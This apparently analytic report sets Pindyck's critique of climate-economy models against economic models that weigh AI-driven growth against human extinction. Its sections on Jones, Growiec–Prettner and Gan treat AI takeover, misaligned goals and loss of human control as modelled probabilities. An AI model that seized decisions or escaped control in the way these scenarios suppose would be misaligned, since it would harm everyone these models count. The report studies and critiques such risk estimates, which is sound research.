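# Pindyck's critique of climate-economy models and its bearing on economic models of AI extinction risk

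## Climate-economy models and Pindyck's charge against them

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that combines descriptions of the climate and the economy. The climate part turns emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2) and other greenhouse gases into warming, and the economic part turns warming into lost output. Economists build IAMs to evaluate climate policy, and especially to estimate the social cost of carbon (SCC), which is the present value, in dollars, of the harm done by emitting one more ton of CO2. A government can use the SCC to set a carbon tax or to check whether a fuel-economy rule is worth its cost. William Nordhaus of Yale presented one of the first IAMs in 1990, and the field has since grown enough to have its own journal.

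In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called integrated assessment models (IAMs) of the climate and economy "close to useless" for policy analysis, arguing that their results follow from inputs that nobody can pin down. Economists now build models that weigh faster growth from artificial intelligence (AI) against a probability of human extinction, and some of the inputs to those models are at least as hard to pin down. Whether Pindyck's objections apply to the AI models depends on which input is being considered.

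### The six elements

Pindyck breaks the economic analysis of climate policy into six elements. An integrated assessment model (IAM) either generates each element or takes it as an assumption.

The first step in the chain is to project how much greenhouse gas the world will emit under "business as usual" and under one or more policies of abatement (cutting emissions). This requires forecasts of GDP and of carbon intensity, the amount of CO2 released per dollar of GDP. These forecasts run a century ahead and vary widely. *Developing a Social Cost of Carbon for US Regulatory Analysis* (Greenstone, Kopits and Wolverton 2013) lists four business-as-usual scenarios that the US government used, in which the world's yearly CO2 emissions from fossil fuels and industry in 2100 range from 43 to 118 billion tons.

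A model then has to convert emissions into atmospheric concentrations. Because the oceans and the land absorb part of what people emit, it must also track where the carbon goes. Nordhaus's Dynamic Integrated Climate and Economy model (DICE) divides carbon among three boxes (the atmosphere, the shallow ocean together with life on land, and the deep ocean) and moves a set share from box to box each decade.

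Concentrations determine temperature, and the size of the effect depends mostly on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming caused by a doubling of atmospheric CO2. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, put climate sensitivity between 2°C and 4.5°C, with about 3°C most likely, but did not rule out much higher values.

An equation called the damage function then converts a rise in temperature into a loss of GDP. It also includes harms without a market price, such as illness or social disruption, using dollar values the modeler assigns. Pindyck regards the damage function as the most speculative of the six elements, partly because nobody knows how well people will adapt.

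The fifth element is the cost of abatement, now and in later decades, which depends on technologies that do not exist yet. The sixth is social welfare. Abatement costs money today and prevents losses that would mostly fall on people not yet born, so the modeler must decide how much future consumption is worth relative to present consumption.

Economists derive that exchange rate from utility, a number that stands for how well off someone is at a given level of consumption. An extra dollar adds less utility to a rich person than to a poor one. The curvature of utility, γ, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. Most IAMs use the form

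u(C) = C^(1−γ) / (1−γ),

where C is consumption; at γ = 1 logarithmic utility takes the formula's place. If a future generation consumes twice as much as the present one, an extra dollar is worth 1/2^γ as much to it: half as much at γ = 1, a quarter as much at γ = 2.

The rate of time preference, ρ, has nothing to do with wealth. It is the yearly rate at which the modeler marks down future wellbeing merely for being later, even if the people concerned are no richer than anyone alive today. Social welfare is the utility of all future years added up, with each year marked down at the rate ρ:

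W = E ∫ u(C_t) e^(−ρt) dt,

where the integral runs from now to infinity and E stands for the expected value, since nobody knows future consumption. (Pindyck writes δ for ρ and η for γ.)

Damages come in dollars, though, and for dollars the modeler needs the discount rate, R, the yearly rate at which future consumption is marked down. In the simplest case, with growth known in advance,

R = ρ + γg,

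where g is the growth rate of consumption per person. In words: a dollar next year counts for less than a dollar now because it comes later, which gives the ρ, and because it goes to people who will be richer by g percent and so get less out of it, which gives the γg. One consequence surprises many people on first meeting it. The faster the economy grows, the less a given dollar of future damage counts today. With uncertain growth matters get murkier, because γ also measures aversion to risk, and a more risk-averse society will pay more to protect itself against a bad future.

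### From one ton to a dollar figure

With these parts in place the SCC is a matter of running the model twice. Greenstone and colleagues give the procedure, which for a single ton goes as follows:

1. Enter a baseline path of emissions, GDP and population, and compute temperature and consumption for every future year.
2. Add one ton of CO2 in year t and compute both paths again.
3. Subtract the second consumption path from the first. The difference in each year is that year's damage.
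4. Discount every year's damage back to year t and add them all up.

As a formula, SCC = Σ (C_s − C′_s) / (1+R)^(s−t), where C_s is consumption in year s without the extra ton, C′_s is consumption with it, and the sum runs over all years from t onward. Abatement costs matter for deciding how many tons to cut, but the formula excludes them because the SCC measures only the effect of an extra ton on consumption.

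The sum covers a long period because CO2 has a half-life of roughly a hundred years in the atmosphere. The US government's calculation ran to the year 2300, but the published scenarios stopped at 2100. For the two centuries after that, officials assumed that population growth would decline to zero by 2200 and growth in GDP per person would do so by 2300.

The figure is also marginal, meaning that it is the price of a small change in emissions on a path that otherwise stays the same. The officials who computed it left open whether to use it for policies large enough to change that path.

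### The Interagency Working Group

Before 2009, each US agency valued carbon in its own way. For one set of fuel-economy standards, the Department of Transportation used two figures, $2 a ton for damage within the United States and $33 for damage worldwide. The White House's economic advisers and its budget office then convened the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon to set common values, and the group's *Technical Support Document* (2010) describes how it chose them.

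The group gave equal weight to three existing IAMs. DICE combines all harms in a single damage equation, and one year's losses reduce investment, and therefore output, in later years. PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect), which Chris Hope of Cambridge developed in 1991 for European decision-makers, calculates damage in each region as a share of GDP. Richard Tol's FUND (Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution) calculates damage separately for eight sectors, from agriculture to extreme weather, based on the speed of warming as well as its level. In FUND, warming of up to about 3°C produces a net global benefit.

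The group gave all three models the same probability distribution for climate sensitivity, the same five scenarios for emissions and growth, and the same discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5 percent. It left everything else as the developers had set it. For each discount rate, the group ran every pairing of model and scenario 10,000 times, drawing a new climate sensitivity each time, and pooled the resulting 150,000 estimates. The average at 3 percent, $21 for a ton emitted in 2010, became the central value.

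The three models behind that $21 give considerably different estimates. At the same 3 percent discount rate, the results that Greenstone and colleagues tabulate average about $30 for PAGE, $28 for DICE and $6 for FUND across the five scenarios.

In 2013 the group repeated the exercise with newer versions of the models. Pindyck gives the new central figure as $33, but the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (revised November 2013) gives $32.

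| Value for a ton emitted in 2010 (2007 dollars) | 2010 estimate | 2013 update, as revised |
|---|---|---|
| Average, 5% discount rate | $5 | $11 |
| Average, 3% discount rate | $21 | $32 |
| Average, 2.5% discount rate | $35 | $51 |
| 95th percentile, 3% discount rate | $65 | $89 |

The group had kept the same discount rates, scenarios and distribution for climate sensitivity. The central value rose by half because the developers had changed the models themselves. DICE now had a weaker ocean sink for carbon, PAGE used less optimistic assumptions about adaptation, and both counted damage from rising seas separately. In FUND, a good part of the increase came from capping the savings on winter heating, which the old version had allowed to grow without limit as the world warmed.

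### Four charges

Pindyck made his argument in 2013 and put it more sharply two years later. *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (Pindyck, 2015), a working paper published in a journal in 2017, reduces his case to four points.

- Some inputs are arbitrary and yet have huge effects on the results. Economists do not agree on the discount rate, for example, and Pindyck blames mainly that one choice for the distance between Nordhaus's SCC of about $11 and the $200 or more that follows from the work of the British economist Nicholas Stern.
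- Climate sensitivity is poorly known. It depends on feedback loops in the climate whose strength, and in some cases even direction, scientists cannot determine and may not be able to determine for a long time.
- Damage functions are inventions. Neither theory nor data can fix their form or their parameters at high temperatures, so developers make them up.
- IAMs yield no information about how likely a climate catastrophe is or how bad it would be, although that possibility ought to be the main reason for a strict policy.

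Pindyck's charge about discounting is strong, but he overstates it when he adds that a model is hardly needed because whoever picks the discount rate has more or less picked the SCC. The discount rate does have the largest effect. Lowering it from 5 percent to 2.5 percent multiplied the 2010 estimate by seven. But at a fixed 3 percent, PAGE's estimate was about five times FUND's, and the 2013 revisions raised the central value by half without changing the discount rate. If anything, this supports his wider case, because it means that modelers can also change the result by changing the equations.

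Pindyck's charge is worded too strongly on catastrophe. Greenstone and colleagues point out that DICE includes an expected loss from low-probability catastrophes and PAGE models them as chance events; of the three models, only FUND leaves them out. In the 2009 version of PAGE, a catastrophe becomes possible once warming passes a threshold somewhere between 2°C and 4°C, and if it happens, the European Union loses a further 5 to 25 percent of its GDP. But those percentages have no better support than the rest of the damage function, so that part of the charge stands.

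In the 2015 paper, Pindyck also makes a different kind of charge, about honesty. He writes that "close to useless" had been generous, because a big computer model lends a "veneer of scientific legitimacy" to what is essentially the modeler's opinion. This is unfair to the Working Group in one respect, because in its 2010 document it called its estimates provisional, listed their gaps at length and urged agencies to consider the full range of values. But a regulation passes a cost-benefit test or fails it, and in practice the central number can decide which. Greenstone and colleagues describe greenhouse-gas standards for cars that would cost about $350 billion and bring benefits of about $280 billion, excluding drivers' fuel savings and the value of the CO2 reductions. Valuing the CO2 at the central SCC turns a net loss of nearly $70 billion into a net gain of more than $100 billion.

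### Ignorance as a reason to act

Pindyck nevertheless argues for climate policy. He compares abatement to insurance. Society pays a premium now to make an unlikely catastrophe even less likely, and people buy insurance because they do not know whether their house will burn down.

He explained the idea in economic terms in *Pricing Carbon When We Don't Know the Right Price*, an essay the Cato Institute published in 2013. A climate disaster would leave people much poorer, and poorer people value an extra dollar more. Protection that pays off in a disaster therefore deserves a low discount rate, possibly a negative one. The formula R = ρ + γg gives the same result, because g is negative in a disaster and the term γg then lowers the rate.

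In the same essay, Pindyck recommended imposing a carbon tax immediately at the Working Group's figure, which he rounded to $20 and called a "rough and politically acceptable lower bound". In the journal article he was more guarded and attributed the proposal to "some". He wanted to act quickly because a tax of any size would establish that carbon has a cost, which buyers and sellers would see in prices, and legislators could adjust the rate as they learned more.

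Pindyck takes the $20 figure from models he thinks are close to useless, which is somewhat awkward. The figure is fine as a convention that politicians might agree on. But treating it as a lower bound means trusting the models' estimate of ordinary, non-catastrophic damage, which rests on damage functions he says their developers made up. The insurance argument is also incomplete, because whether a policy is worth buying depends on the premium and the chance of the disaster, and someone still has to supply rough numbers for both. Pindyck accepts this and proposes asking experts for them.

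Pindyck credits Nordhaus's early work with showing how emissions, temperature and economic output are related, and he recommends DICE for teaching. He does not want economists to stop building models altogether, but he objects to deriving policy from the models' results.

Models of AI growth and extinction can be read in the same way. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks under what conditions society should continue or stop rapid AI progress. According to notes on an earlier talk by Jones, from the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2023), his simple model "requires calibrating the existential risk", so someone has to supply the probability of extinction before the model can give an answer. The welfare calculation is the same as in IAMs, and its results depend on the same curvature, time preference and growth rate. For one combination of values, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates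 that a benevolent planner would accept certain human extinction only if it came at least 195.91 years after an AI takeover. The arithmetic is correct to two decimal places, but it uses a growth rate for an economy that nobody has ever observed.

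## How models of AI growth against extinction work

Models that weigh AI growth against extinction risk are far smaller than climate integrated assessment models (IAMs). The best-known one fits on one line and a reader can solve it by hand, so it is much easier to see where its answer comes from.

### Jones's first model

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published a year later in *American Economic Review: Insights*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposes that society can use an advanced AI for T years. During those years consumption grows at the rate g, so each person ends up consuming e^(gT) times as much as before. Each year also carries a probability δ that the AI kills everyone, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). The only decision is how large to make T.

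Jones's model is static. All the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and if anyone survives, people consume the same amount every year from then on. T therefore measures how heavily society uses the AI, in years' worth of use, so "40 years" does not mean a date four decades away. Because every future year is the same, the rate of time preference ρ, the parameter Pindyck criticizes most in the climate models, scales total welfare without changing the best T. The same is true of the size of the population.

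The planner, an imaginary decision-maker who cares about everyone's welfare, needs to know how bad death is. Jones sets the utility of death at zero and describes the value of being alive by v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Economists estimate the value of a life from choices such as how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs. A typical figure for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left is $10 million, or $250,000 a year. Consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6.

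With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), a year of life starts out worth v and growth adds gT to it. The planner therefore maximizes

e^(−δT) × (v + gT).

Using the AI a little longer raises the bracket at the rate g and costs a share δ of everything in it. The planner should stop when the gain no longer covers the loss:

g = δ(v + gT), which gives T* = 1/δ − v/g.

If T* is negative, the best choice is never to use the AI. Jones also states the same condition in terms of v, the value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption. Richer people place a higher value on staying alive, so v rises as consumption grows, and society should keep using the AI until v reaches g/δ.

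In Jones's example, g is 10 percent, δ is 1 percent and v is 6, so T* = 100 − 60 = 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises by a factor of e^4, or about 55, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. If δ is 2 percent, the formula gives 50 − 60, which is negative, so society should never switch the AI on. In the table below, the rows for 1 and 2 percent come from Jones's own table, and the other two are calculated with his formula.

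| Yearly extinction hazard δ | Best length of use T* | Consumption afterwards | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 years | 1.2 million times today's | 50% |
| 1% | 40 years | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 years | 1.9 times today's | 10% |
| 2% | 0 | unchanged | 0 |

The AI is worth using as long as δ is below g/v, which is about 1.7 percent a year. Growth matters as much as danger, since at δ = 1 percent the AI is worth using only if it delivers growth of more than 6 percent a year. US growth has averaged about 2 percent a year over the past 150 years, and Jones says he picked 10 percent for growth with AI to give it the benefit of the doubt.

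In the top row, the planner accepts a greater chance of extinction even though the AI is safer, because society then uses it for much longer. As δ shrinks toward zero, the total risk the planner accepts climbs toward 63 percent. This happens because, under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption is worth the same, even to someone already a million times richer than an American today. With γ = 2 and δ = 1 percent, T* drops to 4.5 years and the chance of extinction to 4 percent.

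Jones calls his two values of δ "completely made up", and he writes at the start that "the answer will surely depend on parameters that we cannot precisely quantify". According to Stanford GSB Insights (2024), he also warns readers against taking his results as predictions or prescriptions. Pindyck's criticism that arbitrary inputs have huge effects therefore applies to δ, and Jones would presumably agree.

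The charge is weaker for v, which is at least based on how people behave. But Jones applies an American value of v to a decision about everyone's survival. Most people in the world consume less than the average American, and Jones himself points out that poorer people would be more willing to gamble. On the same logarithmic utility curve, someone with a tenth of American consumption has a v of about 3.7. At δ = 2 percent, that person would want 13 years of AI and accept a 23 percent chance of extinction, while the average American would want none.

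Economists also estimate v from small risks to individuals. In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance of human extinction is as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same chance of dying in both cases. He acknowledges that many people see extinction as worse, and that their view would lower the risk worth taking.

### Jones's second model

In the second model time passes properly, and society decides only once. If it adopts AI, everyone dies immediately with probability p. If they survive, consumption grows faster forever and people may also live longer. (Jones writes δ for this probability too, although it is now a single gamble and no longer a yearly hazard.) Welfare, U, is the same discounted sum of utility as in IAMs, except that Jones multiplies each year's utility by the population, which grows at the birth rate b minus the death rate m.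 Adopting AI is worthwhile if (1 − p) × U(with AI) exceeds U(without AI). The highest acceptable risk is therefore

p* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI).

If a successful AI would double welfare, for instance, the planner should accept any risk up to 50 percent.

Jones again sets v at 6. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. He sets ρ − b at 1 percent. With AI, either growth rises to 10 percent or there is a "singularity", meaning that consumption becomes infinite at once. The death rate either stays at 1 percent or falls to 0.5 percent, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest acceptable chance of extinction in each case.

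| Curvature γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Singularity, same mortality | Singularity, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The cutoffs fall sharply after the first row because, at γ = 2 or 3, utility cannot rise above a modest limit, however much consumption grows.

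Jones says that this approach avoids the need to choose a value for the extinction risk. That is only partly true, because anyone who wants to act on a cutoff of 4.9 percent still has to judge whether the real risk is above or below it. But they can do this with a less precise estimate than the first model requires. Somebody who thinks the risk is between 10 and 30 percent can use the cutoff as it is, while somebody who thinks it is between 1 and 10 percent would have to narrow the estimate first.

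### Longer lives

When γ is 2 or more, halving mortality changes the cutoffs far more than a singularity does. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk. Both are chances of dying, so a gain in one directly offsets a loss in the other, whereas extra consumption adds almost no utility when γ is that high.

A death rate works like a discount rate because people who have died get nothing from later years. In the model, the combined rate is ρ − b + m, which is 2 percent without AI and 1.5 percent if AI halves mortality. A constant yearly benefit is worth 1/0.02 = 50 times its yearly amount at 2 percent and 1/0.015 ≈ 67 times at 1.5 percent. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 50/67, or about 25 percent, even without any extra growth.

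The full formula leads to the same conclusion. At γ = 2, halving mortality while leaving growth at 2 percent gives a cutoff of about 26 percent, and raising growth to 10 percent adds only three points. In these cases, the cutoff depends mostly on medical progress, which Jones assumes. He motivates the assumption with the use of AI in protein folding, drug discovery and image evaluation, but nothing he cites supports a halving of the death rate over some other figure.

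The result does not depend on counting extra people, even though a fixed birth rate and fewer deaths mean a larger population. Only the difference between ρ and b enters the formula, so the same table also describes a society with no births and a time preference of 1 percent, where only the people now alive count. They too would accept a 29 percent chance of dying at once in exchange for fast growth and twice the life expectancy. Jones addresses the concern about extra people with a different example, in which the same number of people are born every year and each lives a fixed number of years. Without discounting, a utilitarian in that world would accept a risk of up to 50 percent to double the length of life.

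Halving mortality raises the cutoff far more when the model places more weight on the future. Jones lowers ρ − b to −0.45 percent, which leaves a combined rate of 0.55 percent without AI and 0.05 percent if mortality halves. For a singularity at γ = 2, the cutoff is then 3.1 percent with unchanged mortality and 91.2 percent with half the mortality. Nearly all of the 91.2 percent comes from dividing one very small rate by another. If AI cut the death rate to 0.6 percent instead of 0.5, the cutoff would be about 74 percent. Changing an invented death rate by a tenth of a percentage point thus changes the cutoff by 17 or 18 points, a sensitivity as bad as any Pindyck found in the climate models.

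### How much being alive is worth

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, also compute acceptable risks, for a wider range of disasters. *The Economics of p(doom)* begins with four events. Transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p1. It takes over the important decisions with probability p2. Its goals then conflict with human flourishing from the outset with probability p3. If they don't, they may still go wrong later in a way that nobody can correct, which has probability p4. The chance of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of control that the two economists count with it, is

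p(doom) = p1·p2·p3 + p1·p2·(1 − p3)·p4.

If all four probabilities are one half, this gives 19 percent. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates for the four probabilities, so they offer a few illustrative combinations and make no prediction. Instead, they calculate how much risk a planner should tolerate and how much the planner should pay to remove it.

They assume growth of 1.75 percent a year if AI does not take over and between 5 and 40 percent if it does, because output would then grow as fast as people and machines could add computing power and robots. In their view, explosive growth requires a takeover because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. This strong assumption rules out fast growth without the danger. If obedient AI could deliver most of the growth, the trade-off would be less severe. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions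 a different premise of this literature, that a superintelligent AI with goals unlike ours will harm people.

In their baseline, Growiec and Prettner assume a time preference of 3 percent, growth of 30 percent after a takeover and γ = 1.5. Developing transformative AI is then worthwhile only if the risk of immediate extinction is below 0.28 percent. If the main danger is instead that the AI's goals go wrong and it kills everyone 50 years later, the probability of that must be below 1.2 percent. If the extinction hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never develop the technology. Growiec and Prettner conclude that transformative AI must be almost completely safe to be worth having, and that the world spends far too little on making it safe.

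The 0.28 percent is far below every figure in Jones's table, although a γ of 1.5 lies between his first two rows and the assumed growth is three times as fast as his. The difference comes from how the models value being alive. Jones adjusts his utility function until a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as the American evidence suggests. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the minimum consumption a person needs to survive, and measure consumption in multiples of that minimum. Their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum. That number looks like yearly consumption in dollars, in which case the model assumes that a person can survive on one dollar a year.

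At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 times a year's consumption. Using Jones's 6 instead, with every other baseline number unchanged, raises the tolerable risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent. At γ = 2, the increase is from roughly 0.001 percent to about 8 percent. So the finding that a planner with realistic risk aversion would tolerate almost no risk comes largely from the choice of units. Evidence could settle this question, unlike the choice of δ, and it favors Jones's number.

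The result about spending holds up better. With logarithmic utility and the same growth and time preference, the planner would give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Using Jones's v of 6 lowers this only to about 80 percent. The sacrifice is also smaller than it sounds, because in an economy growing by 30 percent a year, giving up 87.5 percent of consumption delays each standard of living by about seven years, although the first few years would be very hard. These figures are for removing the risk entirely. Growiec and Prettner do not model whether spending can do that, a question Jones took up in a 2025 paper on safety spending.

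In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), the zero point causes a problem in the opposite direction. The paper works out when ordinary households would veto AI development because they cannot buy shares in the companies that profit from it, even where the winners could afford to compensate them. It sets the utility of extinction at zero and uses a utility function that is negative at every level of consumption when γ is above 1. Taken literally, this makes extinction better than any life, so a higher extinction risk makes households less inclined to veto AI. The paper defends the choice as conservative because it works against the veto, and concedes that a harsher penalty for extinction, of the kind Jones recommends, would reverse the effect.

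### When to adopt, and how fast

Jones's models leave out the option of waiting to learn more, which is central to *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman of MIT. The paper computes how quickly the different sectors of an economy should adopt a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster comes, some of the sectors that have adopted the technology cannot give it up and go on suffering damage. Each year without a disaster makes society a little more confident that none is coming, so adoption should be slow at first and speed up later.

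In their example, society starts with a 20 percent belief that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear. By Bayes's rule, that belief falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 percent after 40. Output grows by 2 percent a year with the old technology. If it grows by 2.6 percent with the new one, adoption in every sector should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60.

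In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster growth thus calls for slower adoption, whereas in Jones's formula, T* = 1/δ − v/g, it calls for more use of AI. The disagreement comes from the models' assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage is proportional to how productive the technology is, so a faster-growing technology also does more harm if it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future more important relative to the next few years, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. Jones assumes that the hazard stays the same however fast the economy grows. No data support either assumption. The abstract of the journal version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), adds the condition that the damage must be large.

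Acemoglu and Lensman do not model extinction itself. Their disasters cause damage worth between one and five times the output of each affected sector, and their households are indifferent to risk. They also have to assume that growth stays below their discount rate of 4 percent, because welfare would otherwise be infinite, so the model cannot accommodate Jones's 10 percent growth. Their 20 percent figure is the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, doubled to cover lesser harms, but they do not explain why the factor should be two. They admit that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty" about the parameters and ask for empirical work on them.

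Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), also at MIT, try to assume less knowledge. In *Technology Speed Limits*, they study a regulator who does not know how much an AI company has learned about the dangers of its technology, or how much more the company gains from success than society does. They prove that a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, revised as evidence comes in, gives the regulator the best guaranteed result. This guarantee protects against ignorance about the company. But to set the cap, the regulator still needs a starting probability that the technology is dangerous and a measure of the harm it would do, which are the same inputs that cause problems in Jones's models.

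Competition between developers adds another threshold. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race between two players to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental work, and compares it with what a planner would do. The planner deploys AGI only if its value exceeds

[I + 2(1 − π)D] / π,

where I is the cost of deployment, π the probability that it does not end in ruin, and D the loss that ruin would cause to each player. If I is negligible and π is 90 percent, AGI has to be worth at least 22 percent of D. A planner who cannot put a number on D is no further along.

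Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, sets limits on risk and delay instead of pricing catastrophe. In the model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of an irreversible loss of human control over AI under a ceiling of about 1 percent. The regulator also promises that no stage of AI development will come more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot take the lead. Gan then calculates how productive safety research has to be for the regulator to keep both promises.

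The numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It expects the last stretch of development to take 18 months at full speed, and its worked example uses a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over that period. If the most capable system were left unprotected, its hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling and would have to be halved 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work would take at least 17.2 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, the regulator would have to break one of the promises.

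Gan reports the risk of catastrophe and the loss to customers separately. Under one policy that keeps both promises, even at the lowest productivity for which it works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Readers can weigh the two as they like, and nobody has to decide what a year of life is worth. But the answer depends on how much a month of research improves safety, and Gan writes that nobody has measured this either. Researchers could at least, in principle, learn about it before a catastrophe by watching how quickly safety methods improve.

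Tom Houlden's extension of the Jones model, written for readers in the effective altruism movement, also lets society delay AI. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind his table of best pauses. The program had stopped at a local optimum, and the corrected results show that a pause is worthwhile in cases the table had missed.

### The climate comparison in the literature

No published work seems to apply Pindyck's critique of IAMs to growth-versus-extinction models, so the comparison is this report's own. But Jones does cite the papers on economic catastrophes that Pindyck wrote with Ian Martin, as do Acemoglu and Lensman. Jones mentions them for their use of the value of life to measure the gain from averting a catastrophe, which is close to what v does in his own model. The notes on Jones's 2023 talk from the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance also refer readers to a paper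 by the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman on fat-tailed distributions and the social cost of carbon.

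## Discount rates and the curvature of utility

Pindyck says the discount rate explains most of the difference between Nordhaus's social cost of carbon (SCC) of $11 per ton of CO2 and Stern's, which Pindyck puts at $200 or more. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate economics that Stern led for the British government, urged deep and immediate cuts in emissions. Nordhaus recommended a modest carbon price that would rise over the decades.

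Nordhaus's and Stern's discount rates both follow from the formula R = ρ + γg, where ρ is the rate of time preference, γ is the curvature of utility and g is the annual growth rate. Nordhaus set ρ at 1.5 percent and γ at 2, so with growth of 2 percent, R is 5.5 percent. Stern set ρ at 0.1 percent and γ at 1 and expected growth of 1.3 percent, so R is 1.4 percent. *Debating Climate Economics* (2019) describes Stern's rate as far below the usual rates in climate models.

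### A dollar of damage a century away

A dollar of damage t years from now has a present value of e^(−Rt). For damage a century away, that is e^(−5.5), or 0.4 cents, at Nordhaus's rate and e^(−1.4), or 25 cents, at Stern's. The second figure is about 60 times the first. (With interest added once a year instead of continuously, it is 53 times.)

The ethical parameter, ρ, accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates, although most of the public quarrel was about it. Over a century, ρ contributes a factor of 4 to the total factor of 60, and γg, the product of curvature and expected growth, contributes the remaining factor of 15. Pindyck gives the historical US growth rate as 1.5 to 2 percent. Using 1.5 percent, with nothing else changed, lowers Nordhaus's R to 4.5 percent and the factor of 60 to about 22.

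Discounting assumptions change the SCC less than they change the present value of a single distant dollar, because the SCC also includes damage in nearer years. In *Estimates of the Social Cost of Carbon*, Nordhaus (2011) found an SCC of about $12 with his own discounting and about $79 with Stern's values of ρ and γ in the same model. Lowering ρ from 1.5 to 1 percent tripled his estimate.

Pindyck's $200 figure for Stern is the price he considers consistent with the cuts Stern recommended. It is too high as the Stern Review's own SCC, which *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (Nordhaus 2006) gives as $311 per ton of carbon, or about $85 per ton of CO2. Stern's own estimate is therefore about seven times Nordhaus's, and in Nordhaus's 2011 model discounting explains nearly all of the gap.

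### How much the model matters

Pindyck claims that the discount rate almost entirely determines the SCC, which makes the model "almost a distraction". The costs of abatement start now while most of its benefits arrive decades later, so whether those benefits count for much depends on the rate, and switching models matters little by comparison.

The discount rate largely explains why Nordhaus and Stern disagree, but it doesn't explain the differences among climate models generally. PAGE and FUND produce different estimates at the same discount rate. Discounting converts future damage into a present value, but the damage itself still has to be estimated. When Nordhaus calculated how severe damage would have to be to justify the international target of limiting warming to 2°C, the result raised his social cost of carbon (SCC) by a factor of two to three with no change in discounting. *Synthesis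 of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, by Moore, Drupp and colleagues, also finds that model structure matters a great deal across the wider literature.

Pindyck's narrower point still holds. An analyst who can choose R freely can get a low or a high SCC from any of these models. The average SCC he later proposed is less sensitive to R, but it still depends on R.

### Market returns or ethics

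Nordhaus argues that the choice of ρ and γ is constrained because, in a growing economy, R should match the observable return on capital. If capital earns 5 percent and consumption grows by 2 percent, then γ = 1 requires ρ = 3 percent, and ρ = 0 requires γ = 2.5. Stern combined a low ρ with a low γ, which implies a return well below the market return.

Nordhaus tested this in DICE. His standard version, with γ = 1 and ρ starting at 3 percent, gave a carbon price of about $4.70 per ton of CO2. Lowering ρ to 0.1 percent raised the price to $43. He then kept ρ at 0.1 percent but raised γ to 2.25 so that the model again matched market returns. The price fell to $5.30. A planner can thus give future generations almost equal weight and still recommend a low carbon price if γ is high enough.

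Nordhaus argues that if ordinary investments earn 5 percent, a climate project earning 1.4 percent leaves people in the future worse off than an ordinary investment of the same size would. He also points out that Stern's parameters, applied to the whole economy, would almost double the world's savings rate and cut present consumption by 14 percent to benefit people Stern expects to be far richer. In Stern's projections, yearly consumption per person rises from about $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200 without climate damage, and to $81,000 in a high-damage case.

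One of his examples is a "wrinkle" in the climate that costs 0.01 percent of output every year from 2200 onward. He calculates that, under Stern's discounting, removing it would justify a single payment today of 15 percent of world consumption. A simpler calculation with a constant population gives about 8 percent, which is hardly more sensible. Even a tiny permanent loss adds up because, at ρ = 0.1 percent, the years after 2200 together carry about 820 times the weight of the present year.

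Stern argues on ethical grounds that a person's wellbeing should count equally whenever that person lives. He accepts only one reason for giving future wellbeing less weight, which is that humanity may have died out by then. His 0.1 percent represents that possibility. Taken literally, it implies a nearly 10 percent chance that humanity dies out within a century, and Nordhaus complains that Stern justifies it only vaguely.

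Market data cannot settle this disagreement. *Discounting Nordhaus* objects that inferring society's preferences from the return on capital amounts to giving a social planner the preferences of capital owners. Nordhaus's argument about alternatives also assumes that somebody will make the better investment and pass on the proceeds. Still, he is right that Stern's is not the only ethical position. One could instead require each generation to leave as much capital as it inherited, or try to make the poorest generation as well off as possible, which would mean consuming more today.

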